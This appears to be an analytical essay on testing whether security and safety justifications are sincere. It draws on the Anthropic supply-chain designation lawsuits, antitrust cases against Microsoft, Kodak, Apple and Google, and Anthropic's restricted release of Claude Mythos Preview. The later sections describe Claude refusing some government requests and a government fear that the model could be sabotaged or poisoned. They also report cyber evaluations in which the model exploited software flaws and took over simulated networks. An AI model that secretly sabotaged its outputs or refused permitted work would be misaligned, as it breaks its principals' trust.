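The record behind the designation was thin. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday. Michael's memorandum, the only analysis supporting it, followed on Monday, and the formal designation on Tuesday. The department's only earlier document was a contractor's background report of February 26, in which Lin found no evidence of the alleged risks. Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before that week. The government cited a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court tolerated an official's prior preference for a result, but Lin pointed out that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering.

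The department's regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael supplied it instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

**Shifting explanations.** On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. A week later Michael dropped the claim and discussed only updates to the model. The government eventually settled on the fear that Anthropic might poison a future version. Michael's memorandum had mentioned hidden changes to new models, so this reason was not wholly new. The explanation may also have changed because officials learned that they had misunderstood the technology. But officials who learn that the main danger doesn't exist would normally reconsider their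 decision, and the department instead kept defending the designation.

Michael wrote that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat, partly because it had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Official justifications seldom reveal another motive, but Lin treated these passages as direct evidence that speech had motivated the designation.

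The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence for this, because it demanded a contract term, not silence, and came two days before Amodei's public statement. Lin answered that news coverage of the dispute had begun in January, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until after that coverage began. She also inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by giving in, because the government said it would fear secret tampering whatever the contract said. That inference is debatable, since the ultimatum implied the opposite. But if the government is right that the contract term was decisive, the designation looks like a threat to win a negotiation rather than a response to a fear of sabotage.

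**A deal after the designation.** Michael sent the email two days after describing Anthropic as hostile. Courts reviewing an agency's decision usually consider only its official record, which did not include the email. Lin admitted it under an exception for bad faith, but said her conclusion did not depend on it. She also cited the threat to compel Anthropic's services and the government's later talks with the company about its Mythos model. She found all of this inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic was a saboteur.

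Nobody disputed that the department could simply stop using Claude. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his six identical notices to congressional committees discussed any. The government later argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum did not mention this concern and that existing rules on subcontractors seemed to address it.

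Australia avoided a finding under one WTO rule because its officials had never properly studied the alternatives to a salmon ban. The American statute works better here because it requires the official to consider alternatives, so failing to address them is a violation. The February 27 orders were also far broader than the stated danger. They applied to civilian agencies with no national security role and to contractors' non-military dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' dealings.

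Some of Lin's signs overlap. The short memorandum, the haste and the missing alternatives could all have happened because Hegseth decided first and his staff did the paperwork afterwards. A sincerely frightened official might also act in that order. The email and the threat to compel supply are more independent evidence, because haste doesn't explain why someone would seek the services of a suspected saboteur.

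Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, criticized the order in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He agreed with Lin that invoking national security can't end judicial review, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses of its product.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

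The D.C. Circuit had already given security considerable weight in April, when it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war.

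In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for it. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in a military operation then under way abroad. The department was therefore uncertain whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

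The security concern doesn't depend on Anthropic being malicious, because a general who doubts that a weapon will fire has a security problem whatever the manufacturer intended.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. It found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The statute allows an agency to delay notice for urgent national security reasons. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the determination itself only on March 19, ten days after it sued.

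At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the law required Hegseth to look for less intrusive measures, and that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority was not persuaded and held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes the opinion.

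Judge Henderson, who had taken part in the April order refusing to suspend the designation, dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words showed that it had different threats in mind. The objection has some merit, because the phrase "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and a restriction that a supplier announces in its contract doesn't much resemble either.

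The facts the majority relied on look weaker in Lin's more detailed account of what appear to be the same incidents. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dispute about the military operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in it. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

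### Why two courts disagreed

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| **Who can pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Actions under review** | The president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the formal designation | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
| **Danger considered** | Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude | Claude might not do what the department needs |
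| **What prompted the government** | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| **Result** | Unlawful | Lawful |

Much of the difference between the courts comes from the statutes, and each court could be right about its own. Under § 3252 the government needed a reason to think that an adversary might subvert its systems, and it had almost none. If § 4713 covers anyone whose product might deny the department a function it wants, an openly stated restriction may be enough.

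Lin's evidence counts heavily against the reason that § 3252 required, a danger of sabotage, but much less against the one that the D.C. Circuit accepted, a fear that Claude would refuse orders. Michael's email is consistent with a fear of refusal, because a new contract could have settled which uses of Claude were allowed, but a contract would do little to stop a saboteur. The threat to compel Anthropic's services is also consistent with a fear of refusal, since a supplier can be both essential and unreliable.

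The records explain less, because Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that the department's reasons in the D.C. Circuit also came largely from an under secretary's memorandum. But there were some differences. The department ruled on a request for reconsideration while the D.C. Circuit case was under way, and Anthropic's second petition joined the first in June. Lin was reviewing the president's and Hegseth's announcements themselves, which insulted the company over its politics and "arrogance", and a punitive motive is easier to find in those than in a purchasing decision.

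Deference matters most when the evidence doesn't settle the question. The D.C. Circuit let the secretary decide how much uncertainty to tolerate in wartime. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but said that even "maximum deference" could not make up for the lack of a basis for suspecting sabotage.

The courts disagreed about what prompted the government, and neither the statutes nor deference can explain that disagreement, because it is about what happened in February 2026. Military expertise gives judges good reason to defer to a defense secretary's prediction about a weapon, but much less reason to defer to his account of his own motives, because it doesn't make him more honest.

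Given both rulings, the department most plausibly had mixed motives. It really did want a model without a supplier's limits, and it had practical reasons for wanting one. Those reasons would have justified buying a different model. The sabotage statutes also gave it the power to shut Anthropic out of other companies' military contracts, and a label that would frighten Anthropic's customers. A useful test of a doubtful reason is what it allows someone to do that the honest reason would not.

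### Where the appeals stand

Before the D.C. Circuit ruled, Anthropic tried to use its California victory there, and the government urged the judges to disregard it, according to Miller (2026), in *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

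In California, the government had appealed a preliminary injunction that Lin issued in March, and both sides had agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Both rulings are in effect for now. Lin set aside the § 3252 designation but left the department free to choose another supplier, while the § 4713 designation remains in force. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling expands the range of activities that can make a company a supply chain risk.

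### Testing a claim that rests on predictions or secrets

The government predicted that Anthropic might sabotage a model, though nobody had caught it doing so. This prediction is hard to refute, because if no sabotage occurs after the exclusion, the government can say that the exclusion worked. An AI company that withholds a model because criminals might misuse it can make the same argument.

Lin could still test parts of the prediction. The claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle depended on a technical fact, and someone who knew the technology refuted it. The claim that a future version might contain hidden flaws was too vague to refute that way. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model, so the risk couldn't explain why it excluded only Anthropic. A company that withholds one model because it "could be misused" is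 open to the same objection if that is equally true of the models it sells.

The department's conduct is also evidence of whether its stated reason was sincere. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after the designation. This is weak evidence of insincerity, because replacing software that many systems depend on takes time, but a department that feared sabotage would probably restrict Claude's most sensitive uses at once. If a company says its model is too dangerous for the public, one can ask whether it also limited access among its own staff and partners.

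Who wrote a risk assessment, and when, is useful evidence even when nobody can judge its prediction. If a chief executive announces on a Friday that a model is too dangerous to sell, and the only risk assessment is dated the following Monday, the assessment did not cause the announcement. If its author was also responsible for finding enough computers to run the model, its conclusions deserve less trust.

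In the California case, the government filed its entire record in public, so secret evidence was not an obstacle. When evidence is secret, courts have a partial solution. Before the government labels an organization a security threat, it must normally disclose the unclassified evidence and let the organization respond, unless it can show a particular need for urgency. Judges can read the classified evidence in private. Lin thought that disclosure and a response from Anthropic could readily have corrected the department's mistake about the company's access to Claude.

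An AI company may also have good reason for secrecy, since publishing the details of a hacking test could help hackers. It could show those details to a trusted outsider and publish the information that wouldn't help hackers, including when it ran the tests, who saw the results before the decision, and which alternatives it considered.

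## Apple, Kodak and Google: security and quality reasons given by companies

A private company that declines to sell something can usually keep its reasons to itself, unlike a federal agency, which must explain its decisions to the public. But under antitrust law, a powerful company that shuts out its rivals has to justify its conduct, and it often cites security or quality. These disputes are the closest legal match to an AI company's decision to limit who may use a model.

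### Harm first, then reasons

American courts usually follow a sequence that comes from the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). Microsoft had used its control of Windows to hold back Netscape, a rival web browser. The court set out four steps for deciding whether a monopolist has broken the law:

1. The plaintiff shows that the company's conduct harmed competition, and not merely one competitor.
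2. The company offers a justification, such as greater efficiency or a more appealing product. The court required a "nonpretextual claim".
3. The plaintiff tries to rebut the justification.
4. If the justification survives, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the harm outweighs the benefit.

The order of the steps resembles the one in employment cases, but the first step is much harder for an antitrust plaintiff, who may need years of economic evidence where a rejected job applicant needs only a few facts. The fourth step also differs, because a company can lose even if its reason was true and sincere.

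Microsoft's own reasons had mixed success in court. The company said Windows sometimes opened Microsoft's browser, even when the user had chosen another, because certain Windows features needed functions that Netscape lacked, and the court accepted this. Microsoft defended building its browser into the operating system's code by citing general benefits of integration, but the court rejected this defense because the company had neither specified nor substantiated those benefits. Microsoft also said that its exclusive deals with internet providers kept software developers focused on Windows. The court rejected this as just another way of saying that Microsoft wanted to preserve its monopoly.

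The D.C. Circuit looked mainly at the effects of Microsoft's conduct and considered intent only where it helped predict those effects, so the sequence is largely a support test. But the word "nonpretextual" also allows a sincerity test, and another court had already applied one to Kodak.

### The patents that nobody had thought about

Kodak sold and repaired photocopiers, competing with independent firms for the repairs. According to Quimbee's *Image Technical Services, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Co*, Kodak began refusing in 1985 to sell these firms the replacement parts they needed to compete. The firms sued.

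Kodak gave the U.S. Supreme Court three reasons: it wanted to guarantee good service so that customers would not blame its machines for other people's bad repairs, keep its inventory costs down, and stop the repair firms from profiting from its investment. In 1992 the Court found enough doubt about these reasons to allow a trial. Some customers preferred the independent firms' work, and Kodak let customers repair their own machines, which is hard to reconcile with a concern about bad repairs. Kodak had also argued that its customers were sophisticated enough to calculate a copier's lifetime cost before buying it, and the Court questioned why such customers could not tell a faulty machine from a faulty repair.

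At trial Kodak also relied on its patents and copyrights. The jury found against it, and in 1997 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, mostly upheld the verdict. The court presumed that a wish to protect patents was a valid reason for refusing to sell, but allowed plaintiffs to overcome that presumption by showing that the reason was a pretext. The plaintiffs overcame it because Kodak's parts manager had testified that patents "did not cross" his mind when the policy began, and because only 65 of the thousands of parts that Kodak withheld were patented.

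The manager's testimony is direct evidence of insincerity, and plaintiffs seldom obtain anything so clear. Outsiders can more often find evidence like the number of patented parts, because they only need to compare what the stated reason covers with what the company refuses to provide. If an AI company withholds a model because of its hacking ability, for example, outsiders can ask whether it also withholds smaller versions that can't hack.

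Courts disagree about whether motive should matter. In 2000 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, declined to follow the Kodak ruling in a similar case about Xerox. It saw no reason to examine why a company had refused to sell a patented part, since the patent gave it the right to refuse whatever its motive. This view is persuasive for a right that the law grants unconditionally, but less so for safety, because a company that cites safety is asking others to accept a refusal they would otherwise resent.

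### Why a judge believed Apple in 2021

In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to the iPhone version of its game *Fortnite*, in breach of Apple's rules. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued. Epic objected in particular to Apple's requirements that developers distribute iPhone apps only through the App Store and use Apple's payment system for digital purchases inside apps. Apple usually took 30% of those purchases. Apple said controlling distribution kept its users safe, and Epic called this a pretext.

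In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that Apple's reasons were genuine, although she had good grounds to suspect a commercial motive. As the Ninth Circuit recounted in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2023), she found that Apple had set its commission "almost by accident" and without regard to its costs, and that the store's operating margins had exceeded 75% for years. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's summary, she found Apple's reasons "non-pretextual" and found that Epic had not proved that a less restrictive alternative would work equally well.

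Much of the dispute depended on how security was defined. Epic's expert defined it narrowly, as stopping apps from stealing data or doing things the user had not authorized. Three of Apple's four protections against such apps belonged mainly to the phone's operating system, which would keep working if people could get apps outside the App Store. Apple's expert used a broader definition that included privacy and trustworthiness. If a tic-tac-toe game requests access to the microphone, for example, the operating system will allow it once the user agrees, but a human reviewer might ask why the game needs it. The judge concluded that central review added some protection, mainly against apps that trick people.

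A company can make a security reason almost impossible to refute by defining "security" broadly. Gonzalez Rogers sensibly separated the different kinds of security and examined the evidence for each. "Safety" is similarly broad in AI, where it may refer to anything from preventing bioweapons to avoiding rude answers.

Apple had also given its reason long before the lawsuit. In October 2007, Steve Jobs, then its chief executive, said Apple wanted to open the iPhone to outside developers while protecting users from viruses and attacks on their privacy. The App Store opened the following year, and its general rules on distribution had stayed the same since. Apple also employed about 500 people to review apps and advertised its security to attract buyers. This doesn't rule out a commercial motive, but Apple probably wouldn't have put so much effort into an excuse.

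The judge wrote that Epic's rebuttal had "only scratched the surface" (Miller, 2021, *Apple's privacy, security arguments pay off in court defense of App Store*). Epic had testimony from Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of app review, who believed that Apple had rejected Google's telephone app on "pretextual grounds" because it feared that the iPhone would turn into a Google phone. But Shoemaker had also acknowledged that the app was the first of its kind and that Apple hadn't known how to respond. The judge found little objective evidence to support Shoemaker's suspicion.

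The judge did not believe everything Apple told her. Craig Federighi, its head of software, testified that Mac computers, which can run software from outside Apple's store, had a serious malware problem. Apple had always described the Mac as safe, and Federighi had no data comparing it with the iPhone. The judge gave his opinion little weight, noting that it seemed to have appeared for the first time at trial. Apple also argued that its commission paid for its intellectual property. She accepted that Apple deserved some payment but found this argument pretextual as a defense of the 30% rate.

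In a brief to the appeals court, EFF (2022) made two criticisms of the outcome that are relevant to AI. It argued that general security reasons deserve no weight, and that Apple applied its policies too inconsistently to be credible. The first point is sound, but Apple had offered more than general reasons. The second is weaker, because a few hundred people reviewing a vast number of apps will be inconsistent even if they all care about security.

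The other criticism concerns how much a plaintiff must prove about alternatives. Epic had proposed a system like the one Apple already used for the Mac. The trial judge thought Epic had not shown that it would protect iPhone users equally well, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in April 2023. The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* objects that the defendant usually holds the evidence about alternatives, so a demanding standard favors defendants that keep it to themselves. Canada had the same difficulty when it proposed milder rules for salmon.

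### Why the same judge disbelieved Apple in 2025

Apple did lose on one point in 2021. It had barred developers from including links or buttons to cheaper ways of paying outside the app. Gonzalez Rogers found this unfair under California law and ordered Apple to stop. The order took full effect in January 2024, after the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear either side's appeal.

Apple then allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on what customers bought through them. It also restricted where and how the links could appear, and showed a full-screen warning to anyone who tapped one. Apple said a study by the consulting firm Analysis Group supported the fee and the warning protected users. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

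Epic complained that Apple was defying the order. At first Apple's witnesses defended its reasons without much contradiction, but the judge then ordered the company to hand over its internal documents about the decision. They contradicted its account in several ways:

- **The date of the decision.** Apple had settled on the main parts of its plan, including the 27% fee, in July 2023. The study came in January 2024. A vice president of finance had testified that Apple did not know what it would charge until that month, and the judge concluded that he had lied under oath.
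- **The effect of the fee.** Apple knew that developers would pay more than 3% to process payments themselves. On a $10 purchase, a developer would owe Apple $2.70 and a payment company more than 30 cents, so it would save nothing compared with Apple's usual $3.
- **The argument inside the company.** Phil Schiller, who ran the App Store, had opposed the commission. Tim Cook, the chief executive, sided with the finance team.
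- **The warning screen.** One employee suggested the words "external website" because they sounded "scary, so execs will love it".

On April 30, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in civil contempt, barred it from charging any commission on linked purchases, and referred the matter to federal prosecutors. She wrote in her order, which Apple (2026) reprinted when it asked the Supreme Court for a stay, that the company had "at every turn" chosen the most anticompetitive option.

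The study's date is the strongest evidence. Apple was free to defend its fee with a later study, because the rule that limits federal agencies to the reasons they gave at the time doesn't apply to companies. But it couldn't truthfully claim that the study had led to the fee. The message about the warning screen is weaker evidence than it looks, because a designer's joke shows only what he thought his superiors wanted. Some warning may have been justified, since people take a risk when they type their card details into an unfamiliar website. But the security reason was hard to believe because Apple's staff had worked on making the warning frightening rather than informative.

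### What had changed

The result was different because the evidence had changed. The judge was the same, and Epic had to meet a higher standard of proof than the one it had failed to meet in 2021, since contempt requires clear and convincing evidence.

| | App Store rules, 2021 | Fee and warnings on links, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **When the reason appeared** | Before the store opened | The study came about six months after Apple chose the fee |
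| **What Apple did about it** | Employed reviewers and checked apps for years | Commissioned a study and designed a warning |
| **Fit between reason and measure** | Review stops some harmful apps | The fee was just high enough to remove any saving |
| **Evidence against the reason** | High profits, a former employee's suspicions and thin expert evidence | Apple's own records of how it made the decision |

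Apple's high profits showed only that it had another possible motive, but the internal records showed how that motive had shaped a particular decision. Outsiders who suspect an AI company usually have evidence only of a possible motive.

A company can hold a genuine safety concern for years and later invoke it to protect its revenue, so Apple's case doesn't show that an honest company in 2021 had become a dishonest one by 2025. The judge had already doubted some of Apple's claims at the first trial, and in 2025 she was not reconsidering whether app review protects people. A company's record should affect how closely people check its next reason, but they still need to check it.

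Apple's internal documents might also have stayed secret. The company had withheld many of them as confidential communications with lawyers, and it dropped a large share of those claims only after the judge challenged them. If she had decided on testimony alone, she might well have believed Apple a second time.

### The appeals so far

In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but reversed part of the order (*Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.*, 2025). The court thought the complete ban on commissions went too far and Apple should be able to charge something for linked purchases.

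In May 2026, Apple asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether a company can be held in contempt for conduct that a court order did not "clearly and unambiguously" prohibit. The Court agreed on June 30 to hear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*) and limited its review to one legal question (iClarified, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*). In August it briefly paused the lower-court proceedings, which the trial court had refused to do (Law360, *Apple Gets Brief Pause In App Store Case From High Court*). Apple argues in its main brief that it should not be punished for violating an order's "spirit" (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). By late November, 32 states, the District of Columbia and companies including Spotify and Microsoft had sided with Epic (Levytam,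 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

The case was still pending in early December. Apple could win even if no court finds that its reasons were honest, because the 2021 order did not mention commissions and the Court may decide that judges must spell out what they prohibit.

### Google's car screen

Under European law, whether a security reason is true matters more than whether the company believed it. In 2018 Enel X Italia launched JuicePass, an app that helps drivers find and reserve charging stations for electric cars. Enel X asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows smartphone apps on a car's built-in screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking's refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025).

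Google cited both safety and limited resources. It had templates, ready-made software designs that outside developers can adapt, only for media and messaging apps. According to heise online's *European High Court*, Google would have had to build a new template for charging apps and said it also had to consider security. It told Enel that it needed to use its staff and money sensibly.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) held that refusing to give an app access to a platform can be an abuse when the company dominates its market. The authority must first show that the refusal could harm competition, as Ashurst explains in *Does the Essential Facilities Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?* The company can then justify the refusal by showing that no template exists for that kind of app and that granting access would compromise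 the security or integrity of its platform. Alternatively, it can show that access is technically impossible for some other reason.

The lack of a template does not by itself justify a refusal. If neither justification applies, the company must build one within a reasonable period, though Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) notes that the company may charge an appropriate price. Practical difficulties, such as a shortage of engineers, can affect how long the company may take but don't excuse it from building the template. Dirkzwager's *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability* describes this as a high bar.

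The Court did not decide whether JuicePass would have endangered anyone, and it left Italy's Council of State to decide Google's appeal. But Google had published a template for trial versions of charging apps while the Italian authority was still investigating. This suggests that the security problems could be overcome, although Google may have needed the time before then to make such apps safe to use while driving.

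The distinction between refusing and needing time would be useful in judging AI release decisions. A company may say that it can't offer a model safely because it hasn't built the safeguards, or because it lacks the computers to run both the model and its monitoring. Either reason could justify a delay, but not an indefinite refusal, and a sincere company should be able to estimate when it will have removed the obstacle.

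The European test could also excuse a company whose reason was insincere, because a real danger to security justifies a refusal even if the managers cared only about hurting a rival. The hypothetical directors who never read their hacking tests would have a good defense in the EU courts but a poor one under the Ninth Circuit's approach in Kodak.

### When a company doesn't have to explain itself

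All these tests apply only when a law already restricts the refusal, usually because the company has market power, meaning it can impose prices or terms that customers would reject if they had good alternatives. In *Eastman Kodak Company v. Image Technical Services, Inc.*, Kodak's lawyer opened his Supreme Court argument by saying that without evidence of such power, Kodak had "no duty to sell them parts". The Court let the case proceed because customers who had bought an expensive copier might be unable to switch brands, but it did not dispute that market power was necessary.

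Apple had 52 to 57% of the market for mobile games, enough for the judge to find market power but not a monopoly. California's law on unfair business practices required Apple to permit links, and by 2025 a court order had made that duty specific. Without that duty, Apple could have charged 27% simply to make money, and no judge would have examined when the study was written.

An AI company with several strong competitors would probably win at the first step, before anyone examined its reasons, so its win would not show whether those reasons were genuine. Whether another law requires it to give access is a separate question.

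Antitrust law also disregards some safety reasons that may be sincere. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the case of a professional society that prohibited engineers from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defense without deciding whether it was true, because the law does not let competitors agree to restrain competition on the ground that competition is dangerous. Apple's security reason was acceptable partly because security helped the iPhone compete with Android phones. If AI companies agreed to hold back their models because they feared that a race would end in disaster, their argument would be much closer to the engineers'. They could lose even if they were all sincere and the evidence supported them.

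## Claude Mythos Preview: safety or a shortage of computing power?

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public, saying the model was too good at hacking. Skeptics suspected that the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone who would want it. Antitrust law would have given outsiders little help in questioning the decision, because Anthropic had strong competitors. The public record is unusually full because a draft of the announcement leaked beforehand and Anthropic began selling a closely related model to the public nine weeks afterwards.

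### From a leaked draft to a public release

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, revealed on March 26 that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft blog post about a new model called Claude Mythos. In it, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other at hacking and planned to give it first to organizations that could use it to repair their own software. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), Anthropic also wrote in the draft that the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that the company was trying to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

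Anthropic's official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on April 7. It described a program that gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text). The company had no plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale. It hoped to offer other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it would first try those safeguards on a less capable model from its Opus line.

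The same day, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had withheld the model "largely due to these capabilities", meaning the model's hacking skills. It added in a footnote that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required the decision.

Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI gave investors a different explanation, a shortage of computing power. At the end of April, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give access to about 70 more organizations, citing both security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials believed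 Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors and that its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to help. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* adds that one person worried that serving more companies could hamper the government's use of the model.

Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying, "Compute is not a constraint." Amodei said that releasing Mythos would have helped the company commercially and that it delayed the release because of the hacking risk.

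Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.7 with new safeguards against hacking, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials*. On June 9 it put Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, on general sale. It had confidentially filed for a share offering just over a week earlier, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Risky requests to Fable 5 in fields such as hacking or biology usually go to a weaker model instead. A version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, went only to vetted users. Both cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that they share an underlying model.

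### Two reasons in the draft

Anthropic's draft linked the limited release to the danger of hacking before the public had heard of the model, so the company did not invent the danger to answer complaints about access. But Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, and a company that planned to use safety as an excuse would have given the same reason.

Anthropic's private conduct is therefore relevant. According to the system card, staff began using an early version widely on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Before that, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had not done with any earlier model. This was a modest precaution against a different danger, and only Anthropic has described it, but the company took it when there was no audience to impress. Its later record on security was less reassuring. Besides leaking the draft,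 Anthropic admitted in April that it was investigating possible unauthorized access to Mythos, according to Futurism. Both suggest carelessness more than insincerity.

The draft's remarks about cost suggest that Anthropic was being candid in March, because a company preparing an excuse has little reason to publish the rival explanation beside it. In April it announced a price but didn't mention the need for efficiency. Its plan had also become stricter, since in March it had expected to widen access gradually and in April it no longer intended a general release of this model. It had spent the intervening weeks using Mythos Preview to find thousands of software flaws, which could have made it more cautious. It may also have left out efficiency because an announcement is clearer with one reason than with two. The word "largely" in the system card allows for a second, unstated reason.

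The but-for questions from employment law don't separate the two reasons here. Anthropic would probably have withheld even a harmless model for a while, because the draft made efficiency a condition of general release. It would probably also have withheld this model even if it had enough computing power, because it planned to give defenders a head start. If so, each reason was sufficient and neither was a but-for cause. An announcement that mentioned only hacking would then be true, but it would hide that the public would have had to wait even without the hacking risk.

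According to the footnote about the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic went further than its own rules required, which is to its credit. But this meant that no rule written beforehand defined how much hacking ability was too much or what would end the restriction.

### The evidence of danger

Unlike the European Communities in the hormones dispute, Anthropic had evidence about the specific model it restricted. In one test, CyberGym, a model receives a description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next best model, succeeded on 67%.

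A second test used an old version of the Firefox browser with flaws that Mozilla had since fixed. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had turned such flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably over 250 trials. This result is less alarming because Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. But Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

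Anthropic also reported finding thousands of serious flaws in software in use, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outsiders could not check most of these findings in April because Anthropic withheld the details, which would have helped attackers exploit flaws that had not been fixed. For many of the findings, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the withheld document. The code does not reveal the contents, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can use the code to confirm that it is the one the company had in April.

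*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is better evidence because the institute has no model to sell. The institute built a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The networks had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

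In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi gives the most forceful version of the defenders' case. He thinks OpenAI withheld GPT-2 out of general caution, whereas Anthropic faced a specific danger, that anyone with a credit card could have used Mythos to find unknown flaws in "essentially all the software on Earth". The tests support the contrast with GPT-2 but don't fully support the rest of his argument, because finding a flaw in a program is easier than breaking into an organization with layers of protection. Anthropic would probably still pass the WTO's test, since it had specific results that reasonably supported a restriction.

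### Could cheaper models do the same?

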